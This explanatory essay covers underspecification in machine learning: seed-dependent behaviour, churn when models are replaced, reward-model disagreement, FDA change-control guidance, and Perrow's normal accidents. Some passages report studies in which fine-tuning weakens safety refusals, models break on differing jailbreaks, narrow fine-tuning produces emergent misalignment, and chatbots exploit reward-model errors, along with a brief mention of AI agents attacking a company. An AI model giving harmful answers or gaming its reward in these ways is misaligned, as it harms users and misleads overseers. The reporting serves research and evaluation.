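In one experiment, small language models learned to turn statements into questions, for example "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?". A model can do this by moving the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front, which is the correct English rule, or by moving whichever auxiliary comes first. The two rules give different results for a sentence like "The unicorn that can sing does move", where the second rule would move "can". All the questions in the training data fitted both rules, although other sentences gave indirect evidence for one or the other.

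When 90% of those other sentences favoured the correct rule, models with three layers scored around 70% on sentences that separate the rules, so they followed neither rule consistently. Models with six layers did better overall, but their scores varied more with the random seed. Most copies scored 100% and some scored 0%. Some copies still learned the wrong rule even when all the indirect evidence favoured the correct one.

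A second experiment used existing models from the Qwen2.5 family. Pretraining 80 of them from scratch would have cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues reset the final layers to random weights and trained the models further on news text and MMLU questions. With 10% MMLU data, the half-billion-parameter copies split into two groups. One group scored near zero because its models never learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, and the other scored at least the 25% expected from guessing.

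All the copies with 1.5 billion parameters learned the format from the same data. But when the share of MMLU data was much smaller, they split in the same way, with some seeds succeeding and others failing. In these runs, a larger model needed less data for every seed to succeed, but there was still a range of data shares in which success depended on the random seed. The runs kept most of the pretrained weights, so they may not reproduce what happens when someone repeats the pretraining.

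In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), Baherwani, Chen and colleagues studied full pretraining runs from the PolyPythias collection, which has ten seeds at each model size. On a simple task of continuing a repeated sequence, some of the smaller models never succeeded. All ten models succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million parameters, and larger models learned the task earlier on average.

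The learning was abrupt and coincided with new attention patterns. When the researchers copied those patterns into a checkpoint from just before the jump, the checkpoint showed much of the ability. They tested each skill mainly on a single example, though they report similar results with more examples.

Scale therefore seems to help most when a skill improves performance on the training data but small models sometimes fail to learn it. In the question-formation result, however, the training questions didn't determine the right rule. A larger model can follow either rule perfectly, and its size gives it no information about which one people want. Today's largest models can presumably learn to repeat a sequence whatever the random seed, but harder skills may still depend on the seed.

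### Fine-tuning and safety

Developers fine-tune chatbots to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, but later fine-tuning can weaken the refusals. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model and a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model on harmless instructions, using five seeds for each combination of model and dataset. They counted how many of 440 unsafe requests each fine-tuned copy fulfilled.

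Every combination fulfilled more of them after fine-tuning. The largest difference between seeds was nine points, with a share of 73% for one seed and 82% for another. Five equally safe copies would typically differ by less than five points on a test of this size. But this was the largest difference among 20 comparisons, and the models also chose their words partly at random, so noise may explain much of it.

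*Safety for Whom?* (2026) found smaller differences when it fine-tuned the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B with two seeds. Across 35 matched comparisons, the share of unsafe answers to harmful requests differed by at most 2.3 points, and refusals of harmless requests differed by up to eight points. Changing the fine-tuning data had much larger effects than changing the seed. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that repeating LoRA fine-tuning produced variation in accuracy roughly twice as large as the test set's sampling error.

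Repeating only the fine-tuning may miss a larger source of variation, the pretraining run. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) studied 150 safety-trained models with a billion parameters each. They found that the unsafe requests a model answers depend more on its pretraining run than on its data recipe or the seed of its safety training.

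The largest models whose training was repeated with different random seeds come from a study of emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models, the largest with 671 billion parameters, using two seeds each. They scored each copy's answers from 0 to 10 and compared them with those of a copy fine-tuned on secure code. Two models became significantly more harmful with both seeds, three with only one seed, and the other seven with neither.

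The seeds differ less sharply than those counts suggest. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model shifted by 0.99 points with one seed and 2.06 with the other, and only the larger shift was significant. A 235-billion-parameter Qwen model, which shifted by 1.02 and 1.21 points, counts as consistent. Still, the results give a reason to doubt that size alone makes fine-tuning safer, because only models with more than 200 billion parameters shifted significantly with both seeds. Stopping the fine-tuning earlier often avoided the problem with little loss of performance on the coding task.

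### No repeated runs of the leading models

No developer appears to have published repeated pretraining runs of a leading model. Repeated runs are uncommon even for models with a few billion parameters. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) used three seeds for most of its models, which had up to 3.1 billion parameters, but it cites comparisons of training methods at one to eight billion parameters that used a single run each.

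Cost is the main obstacle to repeating large training runs. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) used about a trillion tokens for its three-billion-parameter experiments alone and could repeat only a few of the runs. The repeats mattered because, although the training method improved results on general tasks with all three seeds, its effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points.

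Without repeated training runs, nobody outside the developers can say how much a leading model's untested behaviour depends on its seed. The smaller studies don't support a confident extrapolation to leading models, because scale reduced some differences between copies and increased others. The lack of measurements is also not evidence that the variation is large.

For the largest models, the spread in behaviour between random seeds is unknown. This matters less to someone who uses one fixed model and can test it directly than to a developer who changes the training method and credits the change for an improvement in behaviour. Sanchez and colleagues showed for medical models that judging whether one single run is better than another requires knowing this spread.

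A developer could estimate the spread from smaller models in the same family, but the estimate may not hold for the larger model. In the speech study, the spread in the ethnicity ratio more than halved when the data increased from 460 to 960 hours, and Ginjala and colleagues advise measuring it again for each training setup.

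## What happens when one model replaces an equally accurate one

Someone who uses one fixed model can learn where it goes wrong and adjust their work accordingly. Underspecification affects them when the developer replaces that model with a retrained version. The new model has the same held-out score, so the replacement looks routine. But a clinic may have set a referral threshold to suit the old model's probabilities, and its staff may know which of the old model's answers to double-check. The threshold and the checks rely on properties that the held-out test doesn't measure, so the new model may lack them.

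### An invented clinic with a new camera

In this invented example, a clinic screens 1,000 patients, 100 of whom are ill. A model scores each patient by estimating the log-odds of illness, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of being ill and the probability of being healthy. A score of 0 means an estimated probability of 50%. The scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is −2 for healthy patients and 1 for ill ones. The clinic refers the roughly 105 patients who score above 0.

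The clinic buys a new camera, and the old model works as well with it as before. Then the developer retrains the model. The held-out test contains only images from the old camera, and on those the replacement gives exactly the same scores as the old model. On images from the new camera, it scores everyone 1 higher than the old model did. Two of the ten retina models differed in a similar way, in that their calibration matched on familiar cameras but not on a new one.

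| Average per 1,000 patients, new camera | Old model | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients referred | 84.1 | 97.7 |
| Healthy patients referred | 20.5 | 142.8 |
| All referrals | 104.6 | 240.5 |
| Ill patients missed | 15.9 | 2.3 |
| AUC | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Adding 1 to every score doesn't change the ranking, so the AUC stays the same. With either model, a random ill patient's score exceeds a random healthy patient's by an average of 3, with a standard deviation of √2, so the ill patient scores higher about 98% of the time.

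Some clinics would welcome the replacement because it misses fewer ill patients. But suppose the specialist has time for 120 patients and sees them in order of arrival. With the old model, all 84 ill patients who are referred get an appointment. The replacement refers twice as many patients as the specialist can see, so only about 49 ill patients get one.

Raising the threshold from 0 to 1 would restore every old decision, but somebody would first have to notice the problem. They could do that by counting referrals, without waiting for diagnoses. Among the first 100 patients, the old model would refer about ten, give or take three, and the replacement would refer about 24.

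Counting referrals won't reveal a replacement that refers the same number of people but chooses different ones. Suppose another new copy has the same two bell curves as the old model on every camera, but its errors are unrelated to the old model's. It also refers about 105 patients and has the same accuracy, 96.4%, but the old model would have referred only 71 of those patients. The new copy misses 13 ill patients whom the old model would have caught, and catches 13 whom the old model would have missed.

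### Counting the predictions that change

Milani Fard and colleagues studied this problem in 2016 and called it churn. Churn is the share of predictions that change when one model replaces another. In the last example, the clinic's decision changes for 67 of 1,000 patients, so churn is 6.7%.

Some changes are corrections. *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (2023) therefore concentrates on negative flips, cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. If positive flips are the corrections, then

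new accuracy − old accuracy = positive flips − negative flips.

When two models are equally accurate, replacing one with the other introduces one new mistake for every mistake it corrects. In a yes-or-no task, exactly half of the changed predictions are therefore new mistakes. With more than two classes, the share can be smaller because some changes replace one wrong answer with another. McCoy and colleagues' copies of BERT disagreed on 6.9% of ordinary sentence pairs on average, so replacing one with an equally accurate copy would introduce new mistakes on at most about 3.5% of pairs.

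Retraining on the same data with the same architecture is enough to cause churn. *Locally Adaptive Label Smoothing for Predictive Churn* (2021) is among the first studies to analyse this in detail.

Predictions are most likely to change for cases near a decision boundary. With two classes, a patient whose probability is 0.51 gets a different answer if the new model puts it 0.02 lower, while a patient at 0.99 would need a drop of almost 0.5. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) proves more generally that two runs become less likely to disagree about an input as both grow more confident about it. Training a model to be more confident can therefore reduce churn, but it may also distort the probabilities on which a threshold depends. Atypical examples with rare features are another likely source of disagreement, and *Large scale distributed neural network training through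 online distillation* (2018) suggests that retrained networks may differ most on them.

A developer can estimate churn before releasing a new model. Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models*, treat the next model as one member of the near-optimal set and use measures of predictive multiplicity to estimate the expected churn. The estimate depends on the data used to compute it. In the clinic example, the first replacement has no churn on images from the old camera but 13.6% churn on images from the new one, where every change is an extra referral.

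The usual remedy is distillation, in which the new model learns partly from the right answers and partly from the old model's outputs:

training loss = (1 − λ) × loss(new(x), y) + λ × loss(new(x), old(x)).

A larger λ keeps the new model closer to the old one. *Churn Reduction via Distillation* (Jiang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2021) shows that training this way is equivalent to minimising error under an explicit limit on churn. The method performed well against other recent ones on several kinds of network.

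Distillation on images from the old camera wouldn't have helped the clinic, since the two models already agree on those. But the second term of the loss doesn't need diagnoses, so the developer could include unlabelled images from the new camera. However, the new model would also learn the old one's mistakes and any shortcut it relied on.

Codistillation avoids favouring the old copy by training several copies at once and having each learn from the others' outputs. *Large scale distributed neural network training through online distillation* tested it on Criteo, a dataset of clicks on online advertisements, by measuring the average absolute difference between the predictions of two retrained models. Codistillation reduced this difference by 35%, about as much as averaging two networks did, but it needs only one network for each prediction. Another method, in *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity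 for Predictive Churn Reduction*, keeps both the old and new models and chooses between their answers case by case, using each model's final confidence and its average confidence during training. This method reduced churn more than distillation or ensembles did.

### Better models that make the whole system worse

Many updates raise test accuracy, so they can't isolate the effects of underspecification. But they give the clearest experimental evidence that people and programs come to depend on a model's particular errors.

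*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) tested the effect of replacing a classifier on people who made 150 decisions with its advice. Over the first half, they learned which cases the classifier got wrong. At the 75th decision, the researchers replaced it with one that was right 85% of the time instead of 80%. People then did better than before if the new classifier made no new kinds of mistake, but worse if it did, even though its advice was more accurate on average.

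For example, suppose the old classifier is wrong on 20 cases out of 100, and the user recognises all 20 and solves them alone, so the team gets everything right. The new classifier is wrong on 15. If those 15 are among the old 20, the user still catches them. If the old classifier got all 15 right, the user accepts 15 wrong answers, and the team's score falls to 85 until the user learns the new pattern. The five-point gain in accuracy could therefore come with anywhere from zero to 15 negative flips per 100 cases, and an equally accurate replacement could produce up to 20.

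The same researchers simulated updates in three high-stakes fields and found that training on more data improved the classifier but sometimes introduced surprisingly many new errors. Their remedy is an extra penalty for mistakes that the old model didn't make. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020), which adapts the penalty to each user, reports that this remedy lowers accuracy somewhat.

People can adjust to a new model over time, and engineers can retrain the programs that use its output. But Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) found in *Fixes That Fail* that even retraining doesn't always fix the problems a new model causes. They studied a system like one a self-driving car might use, in which a depth model compares images from two side-by-side cameras and separate detectors use its output to find cars and pedestrians.

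The depth model measures disparity, the sideways distance between an object's positions in the two images. For some constant C that depends on the cameras,

depth = C / disparity, so error in depth ≈ (depth² / C) × error in disparity.

The same disparity error therefore causes 16 times as much depth error at 40 metres as at 10. Wu and colleagues trained one model to minimise error in depth, which makes distant objects count heavily, and another to minimise error in disparity. The second model did better on the team's chosen test for this part, average disparity error (1.21 against 1.28). They then retrained every detector with the new depth model. The table gives average precision, a measure of detection quality where higher is better.

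| Detector | Original depth model | Improved depth model |
|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.91 | 38.75 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.64 | 32.78 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.42 | 27.64 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.02 | 43.10 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN trained on nearby ones only | 30.53 | 34.20 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet trained on nearby ones only | 44.10 | 46.14 |

Most cars in the data are far away, and beyond 20 metres the new model's disparity error was higher than the old one's, at about 1.2 compared with 1.1. Its gain came from closer objects. The disparity test was therefore a poor way to choose a model for the car detectors, which makes this more like a structural failure than underspecification.

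The pedestrian result has a different cause. The test counted only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the new depth model was more accurate, yet one of the two detectors got much worse. Wu and colleagues suspected that noisy examples of distant pedestrians were making it harder for the detector to learn what a pedestrian looks like. When they removed those examples from the training data, both detectors did better with the new depth model than with the old one. Even so, Point-RCNN got its best score, 34.42, with the old depth model and all the training examples.

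The losses for cars are about one point and could be due to chance, since the published figures are single values with no spread across training runs. Both car detectors got worse, which makes chance less likely, but repeated training would have shown whether it explains the losses. The fall of almost seven points for pedestrians is less likely to be due to chance than the losses for cars.

*Fixes That Fail* also describes how an improved model can hurt a system by becoming too similar to another model in it. This can happen even when the model's accuracy doesn't change. Suppose, to take an extreme case with invented numbers, that a hospital runs two models on each scan. Both are 90% accurate, their errors are unrelated, and a doctor correctly decides every case on which they disagree. The doctor reviews 18% of scans, and the hospital makes a mistake only on the 1% where both models are wrong.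 The developer then retrains one model, and the new version is still 90% accurate but happens to make the same errors as the other. The two models now never disagree, so the doctor reviews nothing and the hospital's error rate rises to 10%. Testing each model separately would not reveal the problem, because each is still 90% accurate.

### Reward models that agree until training uses them

Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, which scores the chatbot's answers in place of human judges. It learns from pairs of answers for which people have said which they prefer. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, the usual formula is

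probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

Predictions depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding 5 to the score of every answer to one prompt changes no prediction. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, removed this arbitrary offset with a small penalty that keeps the two scores in a pair centred on zero, so that they could compare and average scores from different models. Their models still differed in other ways.

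Researchers pretrained T5, a Google language model, five times at each of three sizes up to three billion parameters, changing only the random seed. They fine-tuned each copy five times on each of three tasks, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. Accuracy on held-out data hardly varied. At the largest size, it averaged 71.4% (standard deviation 0.8 points) for judging summaries of Reddit posts and 69.2% (standard deviation 0.6 points) for judging how helpful an assistant's answers were.

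The simplest way to use a reward model is to have a language model write several answers and keep the one with the highest score. When Eisenstein and colleagues had two reward models from different pretraining runs score the same sets of 16 answers, the models gave their highest scores to different answers more than half the time on both of these tasks, at every size. Some of those answers may have been nearly tied, so they also had other reward models score each winner. Models from different pretraining runs scored the winners much lower than the model that had picked them. Models from the same pretraining run as that model gave higher scores, apparently because they shared some of its errors. The gap persisted in the larger models.

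Picking the top-scoring answer favours those that the reward model overrates. Suppose each score is the answer's true quality plus an error, both bell-shaped with a standard deviation of 1. The best-scoring of 16 answers will have an average score of about 2.5, of which 1.25 is quality and 1.25 is error. A second reward model with unrelated errors would score that answer at about 1.25 on average, and one whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the first model's would score it at about 1.9.

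Reinforcement learning pushes further in the same direction, because it changes the language model to produce answers that score well. The training objective is

average reward − λ × distance from the original language model.

The distance term discourages the language model from giving answers unlike those the reward model learned from. Eisenstein and colleagues found that the reward models' rankings of the answers agreed less as training went on, especially when λ was small. Part of that decline may come from the answers becoming more alike, which makes any ranking less stable. But that doesn't explain why agreement was much lower between reward models from different pretraining runs than between those from the same run. A developer who replaces a reward model with an equally accurate one should therefore expect the resulting chatbot to behave differently.

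Averaging five reward models, or using a more cautious score that falls when they disagree, gave better results than using one. Groups of reward models from different pretraining runs worked better than groups that differed only in fine-tuning. Averaging couldn't remove errors that all the reward models shared. Language models trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote ones that were too long, and assistants overused formulaic answers. The quality ratings came from a larger reward model and from PaLM 2, another Google language model, so the experiment measures how well the gains carry over to other automated judges, and people might rate the answers differently.

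Using artificially generated preferences, Coste and colleagues argued in 2023 that groups of reward models are an effective remedy. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences and reached a more cautious conclusion. They note that later work by Zhai and colleagues and by Ramé and colleagues made such groups more efficient to build, but only by varying the fine-tuning.

### Rules for changing a medical model

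In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has written down what a medical device developer should check before replacing a model. It lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell a device. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new application for each one. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes the plan's three parts: a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The current edition, from August 2025, has the same three parts. The guidance is not binding, although the law requires some of what it describes.

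Approving such a plan means approving a pipeline before it has produced its predictors. If the pipeline is underspecified, the tests in the protocol have to stop any badly behaved predictor from reaching patients.

The 2024 text recommends testing the changed device against both the original and the most recent version. Testing against only the most recent version would let small losses add up. If each update could lose one point of sensitivity, ten updates could lose ten points. The manufacturer should set the pass mark beforehand, use test data kept separate from development, and check properties that the update was not meant to change. If the device fails and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, the change should not go ahead.

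In one of the guidance's examples, the manufacturer of a patient monitor wants fewer false alarms. The new model must reduce them significantly while keeping its sensitivity within a set margin of the original's. The clinic's first replacement, which raises false alarms from 2% of healthy patients to 16%, would fail a similar test if some of the test images came from the new camera. The FDA does ask manufacturers whether their data represent the equipment and patients the device is for.

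Comparing averages would not catch the replacement that refers the same number of patients but different ones, because its sensitivity and false-alarm rate are unchanged. One question in the guidance's appendix, which nearly covers churn, is whether the manufacturer will rerun earlier patients' data on the updated model and whether it plans to tell anyone if the results differ in a clinically meaningful way. Another is about the criteria for going back to a previous version. Manufacturers don't have to answer every question in the appendix.

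The 2024 guidance's section on retraining and its example questions about retraining and performance include no request for repeated training runs or results from several random seeds. This is defensible for the copy a manufacturer ships, because the manufacturer can test that copy directly. But repeated runs would show how much the model might change at the next retraining, and which properties vary enough to need their own tests. Manufacturers could also misuse repeated runs. If an unsuitable copy has a 5% chance of passing by luck, a manufacturer that trains and tests 20 of them has about a 64% chance of getting at least one through. The appendix does include a question about how manufacturers will prevent bias when they use the same test data many times.

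The guidance also recommends testing changes both individually and together. *MedForge-RSI* (2026) gives a reason to do both. It describes a detector of faked medical images that keeps revising itself after deployment. In one run, the system accepted seven changes at once, each safe on its own. Together they reversed the balance between the detector's two kinds of error, and it then recognised 94% of real images but only 72% of fakes. Ten more rounds of revision didn't correct this.

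Devices built on chatbots raise a further difficulty because another company may own the underlying model. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that changes to the model, its instructions or its safety filters can change the device. The device maker may also know little about how the model was trained. The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on these devices raises the possibility that manufacturers will have to monitor the underlying model as well as their own, but National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that the paper is not even draft guidance and creates no obligations.

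## Whether learned parts make a system harder to predict than ordinary software

To predict how a system will behave, engineers usually start from a description of what each part does. In a hospital screening system, the parts include a learned model, cameras, a booking program and staff. Underspecification leaves some of the model's behaviour undetermined, so there is a serious argument that a system with a learned model may be harder to predict than a system made entirely of ordinary code. But ordinary software also does many things that no description covers.

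### What engineers can rely on

The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) points out that an ordinary component has a written specification, while the specification of a learned one is a set of training examples. The specification of a sorting program, for example, requires it to return the same items in order for every possible list, so an engineer can reason about lists that nobody has tried.

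No one can write a specification like that for recognising a tumour, so developers train a model instead and rely on its score on held-out data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* describes this score as a "contract" about average performance on future cases from the training distribution.

Error rates measured on held-out cases help predict how a system of learned parts will behave as long as new cases resemble the held-out ones. Suppose one model finds the lesion in a photograph and another classifies it when given the right location, and each is wrong on 5% of held-out cases. On similar cases, the two together will be right at least 90% of the time, even if their errors are related. But when the photographs come from a new camera, the held-out error rates no longer put any limit on the system's errors.

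### Interactive complexity and tight coupling

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed his theory of "normal accidents" after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. He argued that two properties together make serious accidents inevitable in some systems, however hard people try to prevent them.

One is interactive complexity. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) defines it as the potential for parts to interact in unplanned ways that people can't see or can't immediately understand. *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on the theory, gives the example of a chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm an earlier one, so a fault in the later stage can disturb the earlier one. On an assembly line, by contrast, a failure in the middle won't interact unexpectedly with a failure near the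 end.

The other property is tight coupling, which means a change in one part quickly affects others and leaves little time or slack for anyone to step in. A dam is tightly coupled but not complex. Engineers can easily understand why part of it failed but can't isolate the failure. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since someone can replace an absent teacher or delay a mistaken decision. According to AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents*, many health care organisations are complex in Perrow's sense, but only hospitals are also tightly coupled.

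Four things failed at Three Mile Island, and three of them had failed before. Operators could easily have handled any one of the failures alone. Together, the failures produced readings that were correct but misleading, and the operators made matters worse by following their training.

Learned parts can add to both properties. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) draws on its authors' experience at Google for the rule "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Suppose a program learns to estimate a room's temperature from two equally good thermometers with unrelated errors. It gives each a weight of 50%. If someone replaces one with a thermometer whose typical error is twice as large, retraining gives the new thermometer a weight of 20% and the original one 80%. A one-degree fault in the original thermometer now moves the estimate by 0.8 degrees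 instead of 0.5, even though that thermometer hasn't been changed.

Coupling can also arise without anyone planning it. A model's output may end up in a log file, where another team finds it and starts using it without telling the model's developers. Sculley and colleagues call this a "hidden tight coupling", because a change to the model now affects a program that the model's developers don't know about.

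Correcting a model can cause errors in other software that uses its output. Suppose a model's probabilities are half what they should be, and another team's program doubles them to compensate. When the developers fix the model, the program will treat a patient with a 30% risk as having a 60% risk.

Feedback also connects a model to other systems and to its own future training data. Sculley and colleagues describe a web page on which one system chooses products and another chooses reviews. Improving one changes what visitors click on, and those clicks affect the other. In a clinic, patients whom the model doesn't refer may never get a diagnosis, so the next training set will contain little information about the illnesses the model missed.

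Learned parts arguably make a system harder to predict because a held-out score estimates only a model's average error on familiar inputs, and the rest of the system, its users and feedback keep changing those inputs. The system's behaviour then depends on how the model handles unfamiliar inputs, which an underspecified pipeline leaves open.

This argument does not depend on the model having goals or a mind, so it applies equally to the genetic scores for eye pressure, which are weighted sums.

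*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses Perrow's theory to argue that complex, tightly coupled systems can fail catastrophically even if each part appears to work as intended. *Viewpoint*, an earlier essay on Perrow and AI, predicts that algorithms will interact directly with each other as they become more common.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) treats a failure as a behaviour that the system already made possible and that its designers would probably have removed if they had foreseen it. It argues that many approaches to AI safety confuse safety with better functionality. The clinic's first replacement model supports this argument, because a higher AUC would not have revealed that the model was overloading the specialist.

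### What ordinary software leaves open

Programmers face a similar difficulty. The standard for the C programming language sets no requirements for what happens when a program performs certain operations, such as reading past the end of an array. A program with this "undefined behaviour" may seem to work with one compiler (the software that translates it for the machine) and crash with another, although both follow the standard.

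Even well-defined software has properties that its documentation doesn't mention. Hyrum's law, named after the software engineer Hyrum Wright, holds that once a program has enough users, someone will depend on each of its observable behaviours, whatever its documentation says. For example, a sorting program may happen to leave tied items in their original order. If other programs come to rely on this, a faster version that meets the specification but reorders tied items will break them. The clinic that set its referral threshold to suit one model's probabilities was in a similar position.

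Sculley and colleagues cite one such failure at the trading firm Knight Capital, whose system lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code behaved unexpectedly.

Separately written programs share mistakes, much as retrained copies of a model do. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program from the same specification. The programs had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more.

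Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But on 1,255 tests, more than one program failed, whereas independent failures would have produced only about 127 such cases. On two tests, eight programs failed.

These shared failures matter because engineers had hoped to run several versions of a program and let the majority decide. The published counts allow an estimate of how well this would have worked for three programs picked at random from the 27, assuming the vote fails whenever at least two of them fail.

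| What the system runs | Failures per million tests |
|---|---|
| One program, on average | 702 |
| A vote among three, if failures were independent | about 1 |
| A vote among three, with the failures that occurred | about 37 |

Voting would still have reduced failures by a factor of about 19, but independence would have made that factor over 600.

About half the faults occurred in more than one program. For instance, more than one student forgot that data points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is 0. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone, or that testing tends to remove unusual mistakes and leave the common ones.

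Knight and Leveson tested one small program and warn that the result may not extend to others. Some supporters of the voting method criticised the study, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had misdescribed it. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting again with many versions of a program, because language models make programs much cheaper to write. Programs written by one language model may share more faults than programs written by 27 students, but someone would have to measure that.

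A trained model can be easier to test than some ordinary software. Once developers freeze its weights, the same input gives the same output every time, apart from tiny rounding differences and the random choice of words in many chatbots. A program that reads leftover values from memory can give different outputs for the same input. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, one program sometimes returned whatever happened to be in a particular memory location, and the answer was acceptable on some calls and wrong on others.

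### What testing one model can settle

The retraining experiments show that a model's training pipeline and held-out score don't determine what it will do on unfamiliar data. Testing a particular checkpoint can still make its behavior predictable. For example, one copy of BERT accepted every false inference in which the subject and object were swapped, so anyone who had seen those results could predict its answers to other inferences of that kind almost perfectly.

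To conclude that a system with a learned part is hard to predict, we also have to show that the system gives the model inputs unlike those in its training data and that the tests miss some of the cases that matter.

Unfamiliar inputs are common in some settings. The National Academies say that many safety-critical systems with learned parts operate in an open world where they will encounter novelty. Hospitals change cameras, dyes and routines, and the feedback loops that Sculley and colleagues describe change a model's inputs even if nothing outside the system changes. But a camera above a conveyor belt, under constant light, may take similar pictures for years.

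Equally accurate models must also differ under the shift. But on satellite images from later years, a model's average accuracy stayed close to the value predicted from its ordinary accuracy. So the premise needs evidence about the particular system, not just a general statement that the world changes.

The low correlations between stress tests support the claim that tests miss relevant cases, since a model's result on one test is a poor guide to its results on many of the others. Developers can train a model to detect inputs outside its competence, but this works only if the training data varied in all the ways that matter, and the National Academies conclude that nobody can check this before deployment.

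Rare failures are also hard to find by random testing, in any kind of software. If a fault causes a share p of random tests to fail, the chance that n tests all miss it is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

In Knight and Leveson's experiment, one program had a fault that sometimes made it return a leftover value, causing 607 failures in a million tests. The fault had about an 89% chance of going undetected in the 200 acceptance tests. Even the least reliable program, which failed almost 1% of the million tests, had about a 14% chance of passing all 200.

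After n random tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The National Academies give one error in a billion as a common requirement for safety-critical systems, and demonstrating that rate would take about three billion tests without a failure. Butler and Finelli at NASA, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, concluded that such testing is generally infeasible for ordinary software too, including redundant versions of it. The formula assumes that the tests come from the same population as the cases in use, so it provides no bound if the cases in use change.

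Testing therefore can't explain why ordinary software is more predictable. Engineers also have to understand how the software works. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that high confidence in a critical system requires a near-complete understanding of its design, and that such an understanding is currently infeasible for learned components.

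In another fault from the radar experiment, a student typed y[i] instead of y[j], so the program used the wrong coordinate for one of three points. The mistake caused 1,297 failures in a million tests. An engineer who sees that line can work out which inputs it affects, correct one letter and check everything that depends on it. When a model misreads dark tissue, its developer has no such line to correct and usually retrains the model, which can change its answers to unrelated cases.

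The difference is one of degree. Large programs can also be too complicated for any one person to understand, and researchers can sometimes predict a model's behaviour from its internals, as they did with the small transformers that read brackets. Still, I think the best reason to expect ordinary software to be more predictable is that engineers can read its code.

### Applying Perrow's theory to a particular system

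Writers who use Perrow's theory sometimes disagree about which accidents it explains. Bloomfield and Rushby count Chernobyl and the Challenger space shuttle among failures that arise from interactions between working parts, which they link to Perrow. *Accidents, Normal* says neither was truly a system accident, because designers, managers and workers had made large, avoidable mistakes. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) adds another explanation even for Three Mile Island, where staff had handled years of minor faults with improvised workarounds that gradually became standard practice.

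If experts can't agree after long investigations, it is hard to tell in advance whether a new system will have such an accident. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts the theory as a starting point but says that applying it to a particular AI deployment requires an account of the relevant interactions. Commentary such as the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), about an attack by AI agents on the company Hugging Face, needs such an account too.

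Many well-known interaction failures involved no learned part. Bloomfield and Rushby's list includes the explosion of the Ariane 5 rocket and the Horizon scandal, in which faulty accounting software led to wrongful convictions of British sub-postmasters. They consider current AI unreliable enough to be a significant source of ordinary component failure, and they concentrate on that. A model that gets many cases wrong may therefore be a greater danger to a hospital than a subtle interaction.

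### Designing around an unpredictable part

A system can be more predictable than its learned components. Bloomfield and Rushby propose surrounding these components with simpler guards, some of which engineers can verify by conventional methods. They argue that engineers can then have strong assurance in the whole system while assuming little about the learned components.

In the clinic, a guard could be a short program that counts referrals and alerts staff when they rise sharply. The program would work even if nobody knew why the model had changed, but it would not detect that the model was referring different patients unless the number of referrals also rose sharply.

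Guards are harder to build when they have to interpret the same scene as the model. A guard that stops a self-driving car from hitting other vehicles has to locate those vehicles, which usually requires another learned component. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge this and suggest several layers of guards, with the simplest ones outermost.

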